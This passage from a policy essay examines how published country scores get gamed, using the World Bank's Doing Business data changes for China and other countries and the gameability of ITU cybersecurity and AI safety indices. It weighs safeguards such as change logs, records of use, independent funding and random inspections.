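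### When the publisher changes the data

The people who produce a score can distort it, as can the people being measured, who are the usual concern of Goodhart's law. World Bank staff altered the bank's own results because governments cared so much about them.

In October 2017, the World Bank's finished *Doing Business 2018* report had China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their rank, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank hired, describes what followed. Aides to the Bank's president had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put it 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected that idea for political reasons. Staff working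 with one of her advisers then changed three data points, which raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank from 85th to 78th.

Georgieva told Devex (*The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*) that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, and the adviser denied being involved. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

Staff chose the three data points by looking for scores that a reasonable person could question. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, whose effect experts disagreed about. Giving China more credit for the law could pass as an honest opinion, and because no other country had a similar law, no other score had to change. Any index built on judgement has scores like this, and a security index is full of them, including every choice between "partial" and "yes".

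The Bank corrected four countries' results in December 2020, as Taipei Times (2020) reported:

| Edition | Country | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Most improved country | Not the most improved |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Outside the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |

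Saudi Arabia was paying the World Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the index scored. Machen and colleagues thought one possible motive for raising the country's score was to show that the advice had worked. In the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), nine of the 15 team members interviewed said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it.

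The errors could also spread to other indices. According to World Bank IEG's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, three well-known ones used Doing Business data, including the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index.

On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business report and promised a new approach. Alfaro and colleagues had just advised it to drop the overall score and the rankings, and to survey real firms about their experience. A 2013 panel had also recommended removing the rankings, but managers refused because the rankings attracted interest.

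The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in 2024 and covered only 50 economies. It surveys firms as well as experts, and it scores countries by topic without ranking them overall. This makes it a useful natural experiment, because if governments work as hard to improve their topic scores as they did to improve their overall rank, they never needed the rank to motivate them.

### Cybersecurity and AI scores

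ITU reports that national plans already use metrics from its index, so governments apparently treat the score as a target. ITU also helps them raise it by offering support with writing strategies, setting up incident teams, protecting children online and running exercises called CyberDrills. It advises countries to look beyond their scores and make sure their efforts have a high impact.

ITU therefore grades countries on measures that it helps them adopt, much as the World Bank did. This doesn't show that ITU has ever adjusted a score, and some of its help, such as the exercises, could build real skill. But a strategy drafted with ITU's help earns points whether or not anyone carries it out. ITU also tells countries that they can improve their position by submitting complete data, so a country's score can rise without any change in its security measures.

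Reforms that follow a low score are weak evidence that the score caused them. Suppose a country's contact person forgets to attach several documents, and the score drops by six points. The contact person includes them for the next edition, and the score recovers. Anyone who studied only countries with disappointing scores would find many such recoveries and might credit the index with them.

ITU's tiers allow a better test, because countries just above and just below a boundary are similar except for their label. If a lower label pushes governments to improve, the scores of countries just below a boundary should rise more by the next edition than the scores of those just above it. Researchers should then check whether independent measurements, such as how quickly computers receive security fixes, improve as well. If only the scores rise, governments are responding to the index rather than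 the threat. Few countries are close to any one boundary, so the test would probably need data from several editions.

AI safety scores are too new for anyone to know how governments will respond to them, but points are already easy to earn. Argentina earned points in the *Global Index for AI Safety* for a police unit that required no new spending. The ministry created the unit before the index existed, so it wasn't gaming the index. But a government that wanted to game it would need little more than a ministerial resolution creating a unit with a suitable name.

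Hollow reform is also harder to spot in AI security than in business regulation. An entrepreneur who waits six weeks for a licence knows that the official figure of one day is wrong. Veldians have no comparable experience of their AI institute until something goes wrong.

### What would make gaming harder

Published evidence lets outsiders check a score. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to release every expert's answers without names, but some experts will then stop answering frankly. In 14% of cases, Doing Business had only one or two experts for an indicator in a country, and a government could easily guess who they were. In security, requiring published evidence also means that countries lose points for what they sensibly keep secret, as happens in the Estonian index.

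Evidence alone might not have exposed the changes to China's data, since staff chose scores they could defend. A public log of every change after the first full draft, with the reason and the approver's name, would have been more useful. It would have few drawbacks beyond some embarrassment over honest mistakes.

**Records of use** make mimicry harder. The World Internet Conference, for example, demands a recent exercise or enforcement case. The main drawback is the expense of collecting and checking the records. Alfaro and colleagues note that Doing Business relied on small groups of experts partly because interviewing business owners cost more. Governments can also stage a record by holding an exercise that everyone is sure to pass or by briefly restricting an AI system that nobody uses. But even a staged exercise does more than a strategy document, because it brings the responders together.

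Independent funding removes some reasons to please the countries being scored. The external panel called the Bank's paid help for countries that wanted better ranks "an apparent conflict of interest", BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. But separating the advice from the scoring wouldn't have been enough in China's case, because the Bank wanted support for its own capital increase. The publisher as a whole has to be able to annoy a large country without needing its support. Such a publisher would probably lose access to the confidential documents that governments send ITU, and its donors might have preferences of their own.

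As an easier safeguard, Machen and colleagues suggest keeping results inside the scoring team until they are final. This has a drawback too, because the review that exposed the Bank's scores to pressure probably also corrected real errors. The Bank's staff made 112 changes across three editions after circulating drafts to colleagues, and auditors found an adequate written reason for all but nine.

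Random or unannounced checks leave governments less time to stage compliance. Suppose Veldia claims 80 measures, each worth 1.2 points, and eight of them exist only on paper. An inspector who picks ten at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the eight, but each fake measure has only a one-in-eight chance of being inspected. If Veldia loses only the points for the fake measures the inspector finds, cheating still raises its score on average. To make cheating lower the score on average, the publisher would have to deduct more than 8.4 extra points for each fake measure it caught, and a penalty that large would be harsh on a government that had made an honest mistake.

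Inspections also need a government's consent, and the governments with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. Rotating the questions from one edition to the next wouldn't require consent, and countries couldn't prepare for questions they hadn't seen. But it would make changes over time harder to measure, and a government that didn't know what would raise its score might reasonably ignore the index. A publisher could keep most questions fixed, rotate the rest, and compare results on the two sets. If Veldia did much better on the fixed questions, preparation for the test would explain part of its score.
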